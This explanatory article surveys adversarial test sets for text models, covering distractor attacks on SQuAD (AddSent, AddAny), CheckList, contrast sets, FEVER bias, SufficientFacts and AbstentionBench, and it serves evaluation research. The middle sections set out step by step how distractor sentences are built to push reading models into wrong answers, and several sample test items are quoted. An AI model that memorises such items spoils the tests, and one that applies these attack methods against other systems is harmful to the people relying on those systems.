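# Adversarial Test Sets as Audits of Reasoning Failures in Text Models

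## What an adversarial test set is and how an audit is set up

An adversarial test set, also called a challenge set or a diagnostic dataset, is a collection of questions that a text model will get wrong if it lacks one skill. The skill can be as narrow as reading the word "not" correctly or as broad as combining facts from several documents. Researchers write the questions from scratch, edit existing ones or pick them out of a larger pool. An audit is a planned test of whether a model has a stated skill. It includes checks on the test itself, because a model that has the skill can still fail a badly made question. The method spread through natural language processing after 2017. By then the leading systems were approaching human scores on standard tests but still failing on questions that people found easy.

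### How a high score can hide a missing skill

Most standard tests, or benchmarks, are built from questions and answers collected in a single round. The makers split these at random, let developers train models on the larger part, and keep the rest for scoring. The score shows whether a model can answer new questions but not how it does so, because any cue that gives away the answers in the training part also gives them away in the test part.

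Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning that it lets a model reach the right answer without the skill under test. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No number of test pictures with the original layout could have shown which rule the network had learned.

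Something similar happened with the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). Crowdworkers read a sentence, the premise, and wrote three more: one that must be true given the premise, one that might be true and one that cannot be. A model sees the premise and one of the new sentences and has to name the relation. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that never saw the premise. It got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The workers had written each type of sentence in habitual ways. They often wrote contradictions using "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity. When they needed a sentence that might be true, they often added a purpose.

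The same researchers then rescored three strong models on the items that the premise-blind classifier had got wrong. The best model fell from 86.5% on the full test to 72.7%, so it had some of the skill, but the full-test score overstated how much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that inference data written by language models contains giveaway cues too. Cues from one language model's data carried over better to other models' data than to the human-written set.

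### Two skills and the usual scores

One skill an adversarial test set can target is recognising insufficient information, which means noticing when a text does not settle a question or claim. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) removes pieces of evidence to see whether fact-checking models react. One of its examples is the claim that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005. The evidence sentence names Dempster and gives the year as 1935, so it refutes the claim. Without the words "in 1935", the sentence still matches the claim on the substance and the discoverer, but it no longer shows whether the year is right. The correct verdict becomes "not enough information", even though the claim is still false.

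*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) starts from the gap between what is true and what the evidence can settle. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) also separates sufficiency from retrieval, because a system may find the right document and still lack the deciding detail. A model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer, names what is missing or asks for it.

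The other skill is multi-hop reasoning, which means answering a question by combining two or more facts. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of about 113,000 questions over Wikipedia, gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader has to work out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then look up his birthday. His name appears in neither the question nor the answer. Yang and colleagues call him the bridge entity because he links the two steps.

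Researchers report results on such tests with a few standard measures. Accuracy is the share of all items that a model gets right. Precision and recall concern one kind of response, here abstention. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were correct, and recall is the share of the unanswerable items on which it abstained. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

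Suppose a test has 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones. A model abstains ten times, eight of them correctly, and answers the remaining 78 answerable questions correctly. Its accuracy is 86%, even though it failed to abstain on 12 of the 20 unanswerable questions. For abstention, its precision is 80%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is about 53%.

When the answer is a phrase, F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Prague" and the model returns "in Prague", precision is 50% because half the returned words match, and recall is 100% because the whole reference answer is there. This gives an F1 of 67%. The scorer averages F1 over all questions.

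### The experiment of 2017

In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), for which crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph, and the main score was F1, which measures word overlap. A year later, the best system had reached 84.7 F1, compared with 91.2 for people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, doubted that such systems understood what they read, and tested this by adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph. Such a sentence is a distractor, which may lead a model to a wrong answer without changing the correct one.

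The main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program first replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". Next it picks a fake answer of the same grammatical or semantic type as the real one, such as "Central Park". About fifty hand-written rules then turn the altered question and fake answer into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowdworkers fix the grammar, and three other crowdworkers remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent tests each remaining sentence on the model and keeps the one that leads to the model's worst answer.

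The correct answer stays correct because the original paragraph is unchanged and the new sentence is about something else. For example, a statement about NBC's foreign distribution does not bear on ABC's domestic distribution. If the program could find no word to change in the first step, it left the example alone. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the cases that had fooled one model and found only one added sentence that contradicted the answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

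They ran the attack on 1,000 questions and sixteen published models, twelve of which they had not used while developing the method. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and no model was robust to the attack. Among the four models they studied closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. Even the successes seemed to come from word matching, since one model kept its correct answer more often when the question shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph.

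People did much better than the models. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, but that drop probably overstates the effect, because AddSent keeps the worst result from as many as five versions, and with five groups of readers, one group is likely to make a mistake on any question. A variant called AddOneSent uses one approved sentence chosen at random, and on it human F1 fell by only 3.4 points. The sixteen models still averaged about 47 on that variant, so most of their drop did not depend on picking the worst sentence for each model.

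A second attack, AddAny, did not require grammatical text. It began with ten random common words and replaced them one at a time with whichever candidate most lowered the model's expected score. The results were gibberish full of words from the question, and they lowered the average score of the four closely studied models to 6.7 F1.

Jia and Liang then tested transfer, meaning whether attacks built on one model also work against others. The four models were BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each as a single network and as an ensemble, a group of networks that pool their predictions. AddSent sentences chosen against one model left the others at 32 to 40 F1, lower than the same models scored with randomly chosen sentences. A distractor that caused errors in one model was therefore more likely than a random one to cause errors in the rest. AddAny transferred far less. It reduced each targeted model's score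 to below 12, but the other models mostly stayed between 45 and 61. The most likely explanation is that AddSent exploited a weakness that all four shared, a tendency to accept any sentence resembling the question, while much of AddAny's effect depended on peculiarities of a single network.

Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with distractors in its training data, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the front of the paragraph and used a different set of fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for one without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

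*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that models passed the human score on the original SQuAD in September 2018, and the sixteen systems of 2017 matter today only because they were the first tested with this method.

### The choices an auditor makes

An audit starts with a claim specific enough for a test to show that it is false, which "this model understands text" is not. One such claim is that a model still answers correctly when a paragraph contains a similar sentence about something else, and tests in 2017 showed that claim to be false. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this step into a procedure called CheckList, in which the tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes separate tests for each. The list alone seems to help. In one study, 18 people in three groups of six had two hours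 to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. The group without guidance found 2.2 serious faults per person on average, and a group given a short description of the abilities found 5.5. The groups were small and the participants graded the faults themselves, although a second grader came to nearly the same totals.

For each ability CheckList offers three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple items with known answers. One asks for the sentiment of lines such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The three commercial services that Ribeiro and colleagues tried got between 90% and 100% of these wrong.
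- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the output alone. Replacing one place name with another in tweets about airlines changed the verdict of Google's sentiment service in 20.8% of cases.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should push the output a known way. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." to a tweet should never make it more positive, yet Google's score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

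The simple tests revealed faults that ordinary scoring did not show. Two research models were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on benchmark sentences containing a negation, but both failed elementary negation tests.

Invariance and directional tests both compare an edited item with its original. The two form a matched pair if they differ in only one respect and the auditor knows the correct answer to both. Without the original, a wrong answer could come from a hard passage or an unfamiliar topic. With it, the auditor can check how the edit affects items the model previously got right. In an example from CheckList, a model trained on SQuAD was given sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor. It picked the man 89.1% of the time. That figure alone would look like a problem with negation, but the model erred only 3.2% of the time when the man was the doctor and the woman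 was not.

The auditor also has to decide whether the edit should change the correct answer. Jia and Liang kept it fixed. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) instead uses contrast sets, which are small groups of items made by changing one test item slightly, usually so that its correct answer changes. In one example sentence, Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once" NASA picked her as an astronaut. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events but leaves almost every other word, and so almost every shortcut, unchanged.

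An audit that uses only one kind of edit can give a faulty model a high score. A model that ignores the edited words passes every test in which the answer should stay the same, while a model that changes its answer after any edit can pass many of the tests in which the answer should change.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and counted a model as consistent on a set only if it got the original and all the edited versions right. On DROP, a dataset of questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, a leading model fell from 79.9 F1 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited items, and it was consistent on 39.0% of the sets. On film reviews the score fell less, from 93.8% to 84.2%, with 77.8% consistency. They also tested a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, which had scored 95.7% on a standard test. In "They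 demanded talks with local US commanders" the last phrase belongs with "talks", and in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs with "demanded". The parser got both sentences in such pairs right 17.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for tossing a coin on each sentence.

An audit needs a human baseline on the same items, because a drop in a model's score means little if people's scores drop just as far. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, and no one answered items they had written. On film reviews, their accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, a dataset that tests whether readers can track who a pronoun refers to, their F1 score fell from 95.2 to 88.4 while the model's fell from 70.5 to 55.4, which suggests that some of the model's loss came from harder items. The people tested were specialists who knew the tasks well, so ordinary readers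 might have lost more.

Test writers must also decide whether to consult a model while writing the items. AddSent did so when it picked the most damaging sentence. Gardner and colleagues advise against it because the items then tend to reflect that model's quirks. Working without a model is practical, since most of their edits took one to three minutes each.

Last, the auditor should state beforehand what result would count against the claim being tested. CheckList does this with explicit rules. For example, a model fails an invariance test only if its prediction changes and the prediction's probability moves by more than 0.1. In the uranium example, the auditor's claim might be that a model detects when the deciding date is missing. The model should reject the statement about 2005 when the evidence contains 1935, and report insufficient information when the date is removed. A third version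 keeps the date but removes an irrelevant phrase, to catch a model that abstains whenever text seems to be missing. If people handle all three versions and the model still rejects the statement without the date, the result counts against the auditor's claim. Passing every item would not prove the claim, since no one can write every similar item.

### Newer models and the catalogue of failures

The models in these experiments were each built for one task. Between 2017 and 2022, audits usually tested fine-tuned classifiers, which developers trained on thousands of labelled examples to return a label or mark a phrase. From 2018 on, developers usually started with a network that had already learned from a large body of text. A general language model, such as GPT-4, takes instructions in ordinary words and replies in free text, often with no training on the benchmark. Its shortcuts may therefore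 come from outside the benchmark's training data, and its replies are harder to grade. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Failure rates measured on one of these generations can't be used as estimates for the next.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) catalogues a broad range of failures in language models of the last two kinds. It sorts them by the type of reasoning involved: informal (everyday and social judgement), formal (logic, arithmetic and code) or embodied (the physical world). It also sorts them by how widely they apply. It attributes some failures to how the models work in general and treats others as specific to one area of application. A third group consists of robustness problems, in which a model does well until a trivial change in wording makes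 it fail.

The catalogue by Song and colleagues covers informal, formal and embodied reasoning failures. Informal failures include older facts interfering with newer ones, undue weight on whatever comes first in a prompt, and confusion about what another person believes. Formal failures include miscounting letters and the "reversal curse", in which a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but cannot name her son when given her name. Embodied failures range from misjudging which of two objects is larger to planning actions that a robot could not perform. The models named range from GPT-3 to o3-mini, several generations behind those of late 2026, so the catalogue is more useful as a list of things to test than as a description of current systems.

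An adversarial test set can include multi-hop reasoning. In one example, a model reads who is the father of whom in three families and must name John's grandchild. It assigns almost equal probabilities to the three candidates (33%, 32% and 31%). The set can also include distractors. In one such example, a model solves a sum about two people's ages but fails when the problem includes an irrelevant remark about a father's age.

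Problems with a faulty premise are the most similar to problems with insufficient information. In one example, Zaid earns $6,000, pays two thirds of it in rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700. The question is how much he has left. He has only $500 before the gift. A model without extended reasoning answered minus $200, and a reasoning model kept correcting itself for more than 14,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Neither pointed out that Zaid did not have $700 to give.

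## Removing evidence to test whether a fact checker notices the gap

To test whether a model recognises insufficient information, an auditor needs texts that almost settle a question. If a text is about something else, a model can notice the mismatch just by comparing words. Researchers encountered this problem first in reading tests and then in fact checking, where a system reads a claim and evidence and gives a verdict.

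### Unanswerable questions and a third verdict

Every question in the original SQuAD had an answer in its paragraph, so a model only had to pick the phrase that seemed most related to the question. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the paragraphs could not answer, and combined them with the old ones to make SQuAD 2.0. Each new question had to fit the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting whales without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, and the Act is the plausible wrong answer.

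The best model scored 66.3 F1, compared with 89.5 for people. The same design had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers that models and people gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers marked by the crowdworkers. Program-generated unanswerable questions were much easier. When Rajpurkar and colleagues produced them with the word-swapping rules from Jia and Liang's attack, the best model scored 89.6, compared with 67.6 on the crowdworkers' questions from the same development set.

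They also read 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that 7 had an answer after all. Another weakness is that the questions do not come in matched pairs. Workers chose the wording of the unanswerable questions they invented, so a model may learn that certain wordings go with missing answers. In 9% of the sample, for example, the worker made the question unanswerable by adding or removing a negation.

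For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, often altering the facts, and label each one as supported, refuted or "not enough information". Under the strict guidelines, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships.

Annotators used the third label when they could find nothing in Wikipedia that settled the claim, so these claims had no recorded evidence. A classifier still needs text to pair with each training claim. Thorne and colleagues tried two substitutes, a random Wikipedia sentence and a sentence from the page most similar to the claim. When the classifier was given the right evidence, training with random sentences produced higher accuracy, 88.0% against 80.8%. But when the system had to find its own evidence and got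 credit only if it found the right sentences, training with random sentences produced 23.5%, against 32.6% for sentences from similar pages. The classifier trained on random sentences had learned to recognise unrelated text, and it often treated related but uninformative sentences as settling the claim.

### Verdicts from the claim alone

FEVER also had a shortcut like the one in SNLI. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the claims without the evidence. It labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Annotators had often made false claims by negating true ones, and 83% of the uses of "did not" in the training claims were in refuted claims.

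The model might instead have learned the facts during pretraining. Schuster and colleagues tested this by training an older type of classifier with word representations learned from a large body of text, and again with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so background knowledge added little for that classifier. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence. RoBERTa therefore used the evidence, but it could get much of its score without it.

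Schuster and colleagues built a test set called FEVER-Symmetric to remove the shortcut. They took a claim and its evidence, such as the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence confirming it. Then they wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence call him American. Matching each claim with the other pair's evidence gives two more pairs, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a model that ignores the evidence can do no better than chance.

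The set has 956 pairs made from 239 originals. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the newly written pairs, and two other models also scored below 60%. Two people who relabelled 285 pairs agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time, so faulty items explain little of the drop.

Changes to the training method recovered part of the loss. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) corrected for cues in the claims by using a second model that was given only the claims, which raised BERT's score on the symmetric set by up to 9.8 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) did not specify the bias in advance. Its gain was smaller, from 55.1% to 60.0%, and accuracy on ordinary FEVER fell from 85.6% to 82.0%.

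FEVER-Symmetric tests whether a model changes its verdict when the evidence changes. It leaves out the "not enough information" label, so it doesn't test whether the model detects that the evidence lacks a detail needed to judge the claim.

### Building SufficientFacts

Atanasova and colleagues built a test set called SufficientFacts to test whether fact-checking models notice missing evidence. They took evidence that was enough for a verdict, deleted part of it and asked people whether the rest was still enough. They used three datasets, and they gave the models the correct evidence so that search errors could not affect the result.

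Two of the datasets were FEVER and VitaminC. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built VitaminC mainly from Wikipedia edits that change a fact (*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*). One edit raised the Toyota Prius's total sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports the claim that the car sold fewer than 5 million, and the new one refutes it. If an edit only adds or removes a fact, one version of the sentence may neither support nor refute the claim. A classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of these contrasting cases, and in 86% once its training included VitaminC.

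The third dataset, HoVer, contains claims that can only be checked by combining facts from two to four Wikipedia articles. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) made them by rewriting HotpotQA questions as statements and replacing names with descriptions that require another article to identify. Their annotators could not reliably separate claims the evidence refuted from claims it left unsettled. For example, evidence that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an English director seems to contradict the claim that he starred in a 2010 film by an American director, but he could have made another film that year. When a further annotator relabelled 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched, so Jiang and colleagues merged the two labels into "not supported", which raised the match to 90%. The wording of HoVer's claims also contains cues to their labels, and a model got 63.7% right with no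 evidence, compared with 81.2% with all of it.

In FEVER and HoVer, where evidence can run to several sentences, Atanasova and colleagues removed one whole sentence. In all three datasets, they also removed single phrases that English grammar treats as optional: prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, and modifiers consisting of nouns, adjectives, adverbs, numbers or dates. A part-of-speech tagger and a parser found these phrases automatically. Removing a phrase was meant to leave a fluent sentence without turning support into refutation.

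The researchers chose deletion over replacement because a new word can also influence the model. If "Columbia Records" becomes "a company" and the verdict changes, either the lost name or the added words could be responsible. Deletion adds no words, but it shortens the evidence and can reduce the number of words the evidence shares with the claim.

To select items, Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on each dataset and kept only claims that all three models judged correctly with the full evidence. After the deletions, they grouped the items by whether all three models still found the evidence sufficient, all three found it insufficient, or the models disagreed, and drew equally from each group. Their results cover 3,000 items, though the *Dataset Card for sufficient_facts* lists 2,600, with fewer sentence deletions.

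Atanasova (2022) notes in her doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, that test sets built with a model's help may cover only that model's weaknesses. SufficientFacts is open to this criticism because three closely related models determined which items it included.

Finally, three crowdworkers labelled each item. They could answer that the remaining evidence was enough because the deleted text was irrelevant, that it was enough because the rest repeated the deleted information, or that it was not enough. They had to answer without using their own knowledge, and the majority answer became the label. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81, compared with 0.68 for FEVER's labels and 0.63 for HoVer's.

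The workers had an easier task than the models because they saw the deleted words marked in red. This makes their labels reliable, but their agreement can't serve as a human baseline, since a reader who saw only the shortened evidence might also have missed some gaps.

The following item is from the FEVER part of the set:

| | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Unison (Celine Dion album) was originally released by Atlantic Records. | Unchanged |
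| Evidence | The album was originally released on 2 April 1990 by Columbia Records. | The album was originally released on 2 April 1990. |
| Correct verdict | Refuted | Not enough information |
| Models | All three correct | All three found the evidence sufficient |

### What the scores measure

The models in this experiment were small classifiers, and their scores are now out of date. AbstentionBench, a later test, covers general language models. The earlier experiment is still instructive because how items are chosen for a test set can largely determine the result.

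Annotators judged the shortened evidence insufficient in 430 of the 1,000 cases where all three models classified it as sufficient, and in 972 of the 1,000 cases where all three classified it as insufficient. The table shows how many of the 200 items in each cell the annotators judged insufficient.

| Dataset and deletion | All models: sufficient | Models disagreed | All models: insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
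| FEVER, sentences | 119 | 137 | 178 |
| FEVER, phrases | 51 | 156 | 200 |
| HoVer, sentences | 156 | 192 | 195 |
| HoVer, phrases | 55 | 151 | 199 |
| VitaminC, phrases | 49 | 187 | 200 |
| Total | 430 of 1,000 | 823 of 1,000 | 972 of 1,000 |

The models were nearly always right when they agreed that evidence was missing, but they were wrong 43% of the time when they agreed that nothing was missing. These figures don't show what share of all gaps the models missed, because that also depends on how often each kind of agreement occurs, and sampling both kinds equally hides their frequencies.

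The table is consistent with very different rates of missed gaps. Suppose that, out of 10,000 deletions, all three models classify the evidence as sufficient in 9,000 cases, classify it as insufficient in 800 and disagree in 200. At the annotators' rates, about 4,800 of the deletions would leave real gaps, and all three models would miss 3,870 of them, or 80%. If the groups were instead 3,000, 6,000 and 1,000, all three models would miss only about 16% of the gaps.

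The fall in F1 also needs careful interpretation, because every model had to be right on the full evidence, which fixed the starting score at 100. Atanasova and colleagues used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the different verdicts so that each counts equally. It fell to between 58.2, for BERT on HoVer, and 69.1, for RoBERTa on VitaminC. On the ordinary test sets, the same models scored between 76.9 and 88.7.

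The equal sampling also confined the lower scores to a fairly narrow range. On sufficiency, the models were right in 972 of the 1,000 cases where they all found a gap and 570 of the 1,000 where none did. In each of the remaining 1,000 cases, one or two of the three models were right. Their average accuracy therefore had to be between about 63% and 74%, regardless of how common such errors are in practice.

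Comparisons between types of deletion are more informative, since all the phrases went through the same selection. The models detected 63% of the gaps left by deleted dates but only 21% of those left by deleted adverbs. Gaps left by numbers were the second easiest to detect, and those left by subordinate clauses were the second hardest. One likely reason is that a claim about a date has an obvious counterpart to look for in the evidence, but evidence that someone "revised" a screenplay still matches nearly all of the claim that he "heavily revised" it.

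Of the three models, ALBERT caught the most gaps but did worst when the evidence was still sufficient, while BERT did the opposite. ALBERT may therefore have caught more gaps than BERT partly because it reports gaps more often, whether or not evidence is missing.

### Why the models missed gaps

Atanasova and colleagues offered two explanations for the 430 shared errors. The models might have relied on patterns in the claims, as in the earlier FEVER experiments, or on facts they had learned in pretraining, which for BERT included Wikipedia.

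Either habit should let a model reach a verdict without evidence, so the researchers tested the models on the claims alone. On HoVer, BERT still reached a verdict on 36% of the claims, RoBERTa on 23% and ALBERT on 14%. On FEVER and VitaminC, the figure was below 4% for every model. The version of BERT that had scored 61.7% on FEVER claims had learned to guess from claims alone, so the two results do not conflict.

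The check suggests that claim patterns and remembered facts explain some of the errors on HoVer but few on the other two datasets. It is not conclusive, because blank evidence makes the gap obvious. A model might report the gap in that case but rely on memory when it has a related sentence to read.

Word overlap is another possible explanation, and it fits the Celine Dion example better. BERT labelled the claim about Atlantic Records refuted before the deletion and supported after it. If BERT had relied on a memorised fact about the real record company, or only on the claim's wording, its verdict should have stayed the same. But without "by Columbia Records", most of the remaining evidence matches the claim. Word overlap also fits the wider results, because the FEVER and HoVer items that the models correctly labelled insufficient shared relatively few words with their claims.

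An auditor could isolate the effect of remembered facts by using claims about invented people, or evidence that contradicts what is true. VitaminC contains some such contradictory evidence, because its annotators also rewrote FEVER sentences to make them fictional. SufficientFacts does not compare those items with the rest.

Atanasova and colleagues also suggested that weak multi-hop reasoning made missing sentences harder to notice than missing phrases. On HoVer, annotators rejected the models' shared verdict of "sufficient" in 156 of 200 cases after sentence deletions and in 55 of 200 after phrase deletions. But sentence deletions also left a real gap in the evidence more often, in 543 of 600 HoVer cases across all three groups, compared with 405 of 600 for phrase deletions. A verdict of "sufficient" is therefore more likely to be wrong after a sentence deletion, even if the models are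 no worse at spotting those gaps.

A fairer test of the multi-hop explanation would compare claims that need one fact with claims that need several, deleting evidence of similar length and importance for each. It would also need a dataset that labels refuted claims separately from claims the evidence doesn't settle. HoVer labels both "not supported", so a model that wrongly treats shortened evidence as refuting a claim gives the same verdict as one that correctly treats it as insufficient.

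### Retraining on edited evidence

Since the models were so reliable when they agreed on a gap, Atanasova and colleagues used them to label new training data without human help. They made three kinds of example from the training claims:

- They deleted part of the evidence and labelled the rest insufficient, provided that the two models not in training both found it so.
- They added a distractor, the sentence from the same article that shared the most words with the claim, and kept the original verdict.
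- They used the distractor alone as evidence and labelled it insufficient.

The last kind penalises a model for trusting word overlap. The second discourages it from reporting a gap whenever someone has edited the evidence.

They tried two ways of training on these examples. One added them to the training data. The other, contrastive learning, trained the model to form similar representations of the original evidence and the version with an added distractor, and to represent the insufficient versions differently. Adding the examples to the data worked better in most cases. The table shows macro F1 before and after retraining this way.

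| Dataset | Model | SufficientFacts | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | BERT | 59.5 → 67.2 | 87.2 → 87.9 |
| FEVER | RoBERTa | 59.1 → 69.6 | 88.7 → 89.2 |
| FEVER | ALBERT | 63.0 → 68.6 | 86.7 → 87.3 |
| HoVer | BERT | 58.2 → 75.0 | 80.8 → 81.9 |
| HoVer | RoBERTa | 64.8 → 77.1 | 83.4 → 83.7 |
| HoVer | ALBERT | 66.3 → 76.1 | 76.9 → 79.4 |
| VitaminC | BERT | 58.5 → 72.9 | 82.3 → 83.6 |
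| VitaminC | RoBERTa | 69.1 → 75.8 | 85.0 → 85.7 |
| VitaminC | ALBERT | 66.6 → 75.1 | 83.4 → 83.8 |

The largest gain on SufficientFacts was 16.8 points, slightly less than the 17.8 in the paper's abstract. On ordinary fact checking, the largest gain was 2.6 points, and most were below 1. Unlike some of the methods against claim-only bias, the retraining did not lower ordinary scores. After retraining, the models treated fewer than 1% of the claims as settled when given no evidence.

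The gains on SufficientFacts probably overstate how much better the models became at noticing missing information in general. The same deletion procedure produced both the new training examples and the test items, so a model could score higher by learning to recognize evidence altered by that procedure.

Another experiment gave each claim the most similar-looking evidence from a different claim instead of deleting anything. Even before retraining, the models classified between 70% and 98% of this evidence as insufficient. Wrong evidence seems to have been easier to detect than correct evidence with a detail missing, although the sampling in SufficientFacts rules out a direct comparison. Adding the edited examples to training improved results in eight of nine cases. RoBERTa rose from 81.9% to 94.7% on FEVER, but ALBERT fell from 80.7% to 75.7% on VitaminC. The retrained models had already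 trained on distractors chosen for their word overlap with the claim, so this test was not wholly new to them.

Some errors persisted after both kinds of retraining. One HoVer claim credits a theory in physics to Louis Harold Gray, William Lawrence Bragg and a man knighted in 1920. The remaining evidence showed only that William Henry Bragg was knighted in 1920, not who developed the theory. RoBERTa classified the claim as supported before and after retraining.

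## Testing whether language models decline questions they cannot answer

A fact checker picks from a fixed list of verdicts, which usually includes "not enough information". A general language model replies in free text, so it has to decline without being offered that option. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without saying what the dog weighs. A good reply asks for the weight, because any specific dose would be made up.

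### The questions in AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions in all. Kirichenko and colleagues, at Meta, drew up a shortlist of 82 existing datasets, kept the ones in which some questions call for abstention, and added maths and science problems. They sort the questions by six reasons for abstaining:

- Answer unknown: nobody knows the answer, as with unsolved problems and future events.
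- False premise: the question assumes something untrue, such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?"
- Stale: the answer has changed since the model's training data ended.
- Subjective: the answer depends on a personal view, as in many moral dilemmas.
- Underspecified context: the text that comes with the question lacks a necessary detail.
- Underspecified intent: the question itself is unclear, for example because it doesn't say which country it is about.

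Only the last two are insufficient information in the fact checker's sense, because more text would make those questions answerable.

Few existing datasets tested abstention on hard reasoning problems, so Kirichenko and colleagues made three from well-known benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths word problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the maths parts of MMLU (exam questions). A program found problems that had text before the final question, kept the originals and added a copy of each without that text. For example, a problem that gives a baker's sales for two days and asks for the total would become "How many loaves did she sell in total?" These copies lack much more than the single phrases and sentences missing from SufficientFacts, so the gap should be easier to notice. Program-generated tests such as TreeCut and QuestBench leave out one condition at a time.

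The procedure does not check that each shortened problem is unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped another dataset, Natural Questions, because many of its questions were answerable without their context, and some shortened problems may be answerable too.

A free-text reply counts as an abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question, even if it also gives a partial answer. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies and matched human labels 88% of the time, which is too imprecise to separate models with similar scores. The main measure is abstention recall, because the models seldom abstained on answerable questions.

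### Size, reasoning and instructions

The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. Recall was nearly perfect on a set of unknowable questions and nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. Model size made almost no difference on average, even between versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. More accurate models abstained more often on the shortened GSM8K problems but less often on stale questions.

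Training affected abstention more. The Tülu 3 family of open models includes a copy saved after each stage of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could test each stage separately. Training on example replies and then on human preferences improved abstention for most of the six reasons. But for underspecified context, recall dropped sharply after training on example replies, possibly because few of the examples lacked context. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify, lowered recall overall.

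To isolate the effect of reasoning training, one experiment compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were also worse at abstaining on the maths and science sets, where s1.1 gave more correct answers than Qwen but often invented the missing context.

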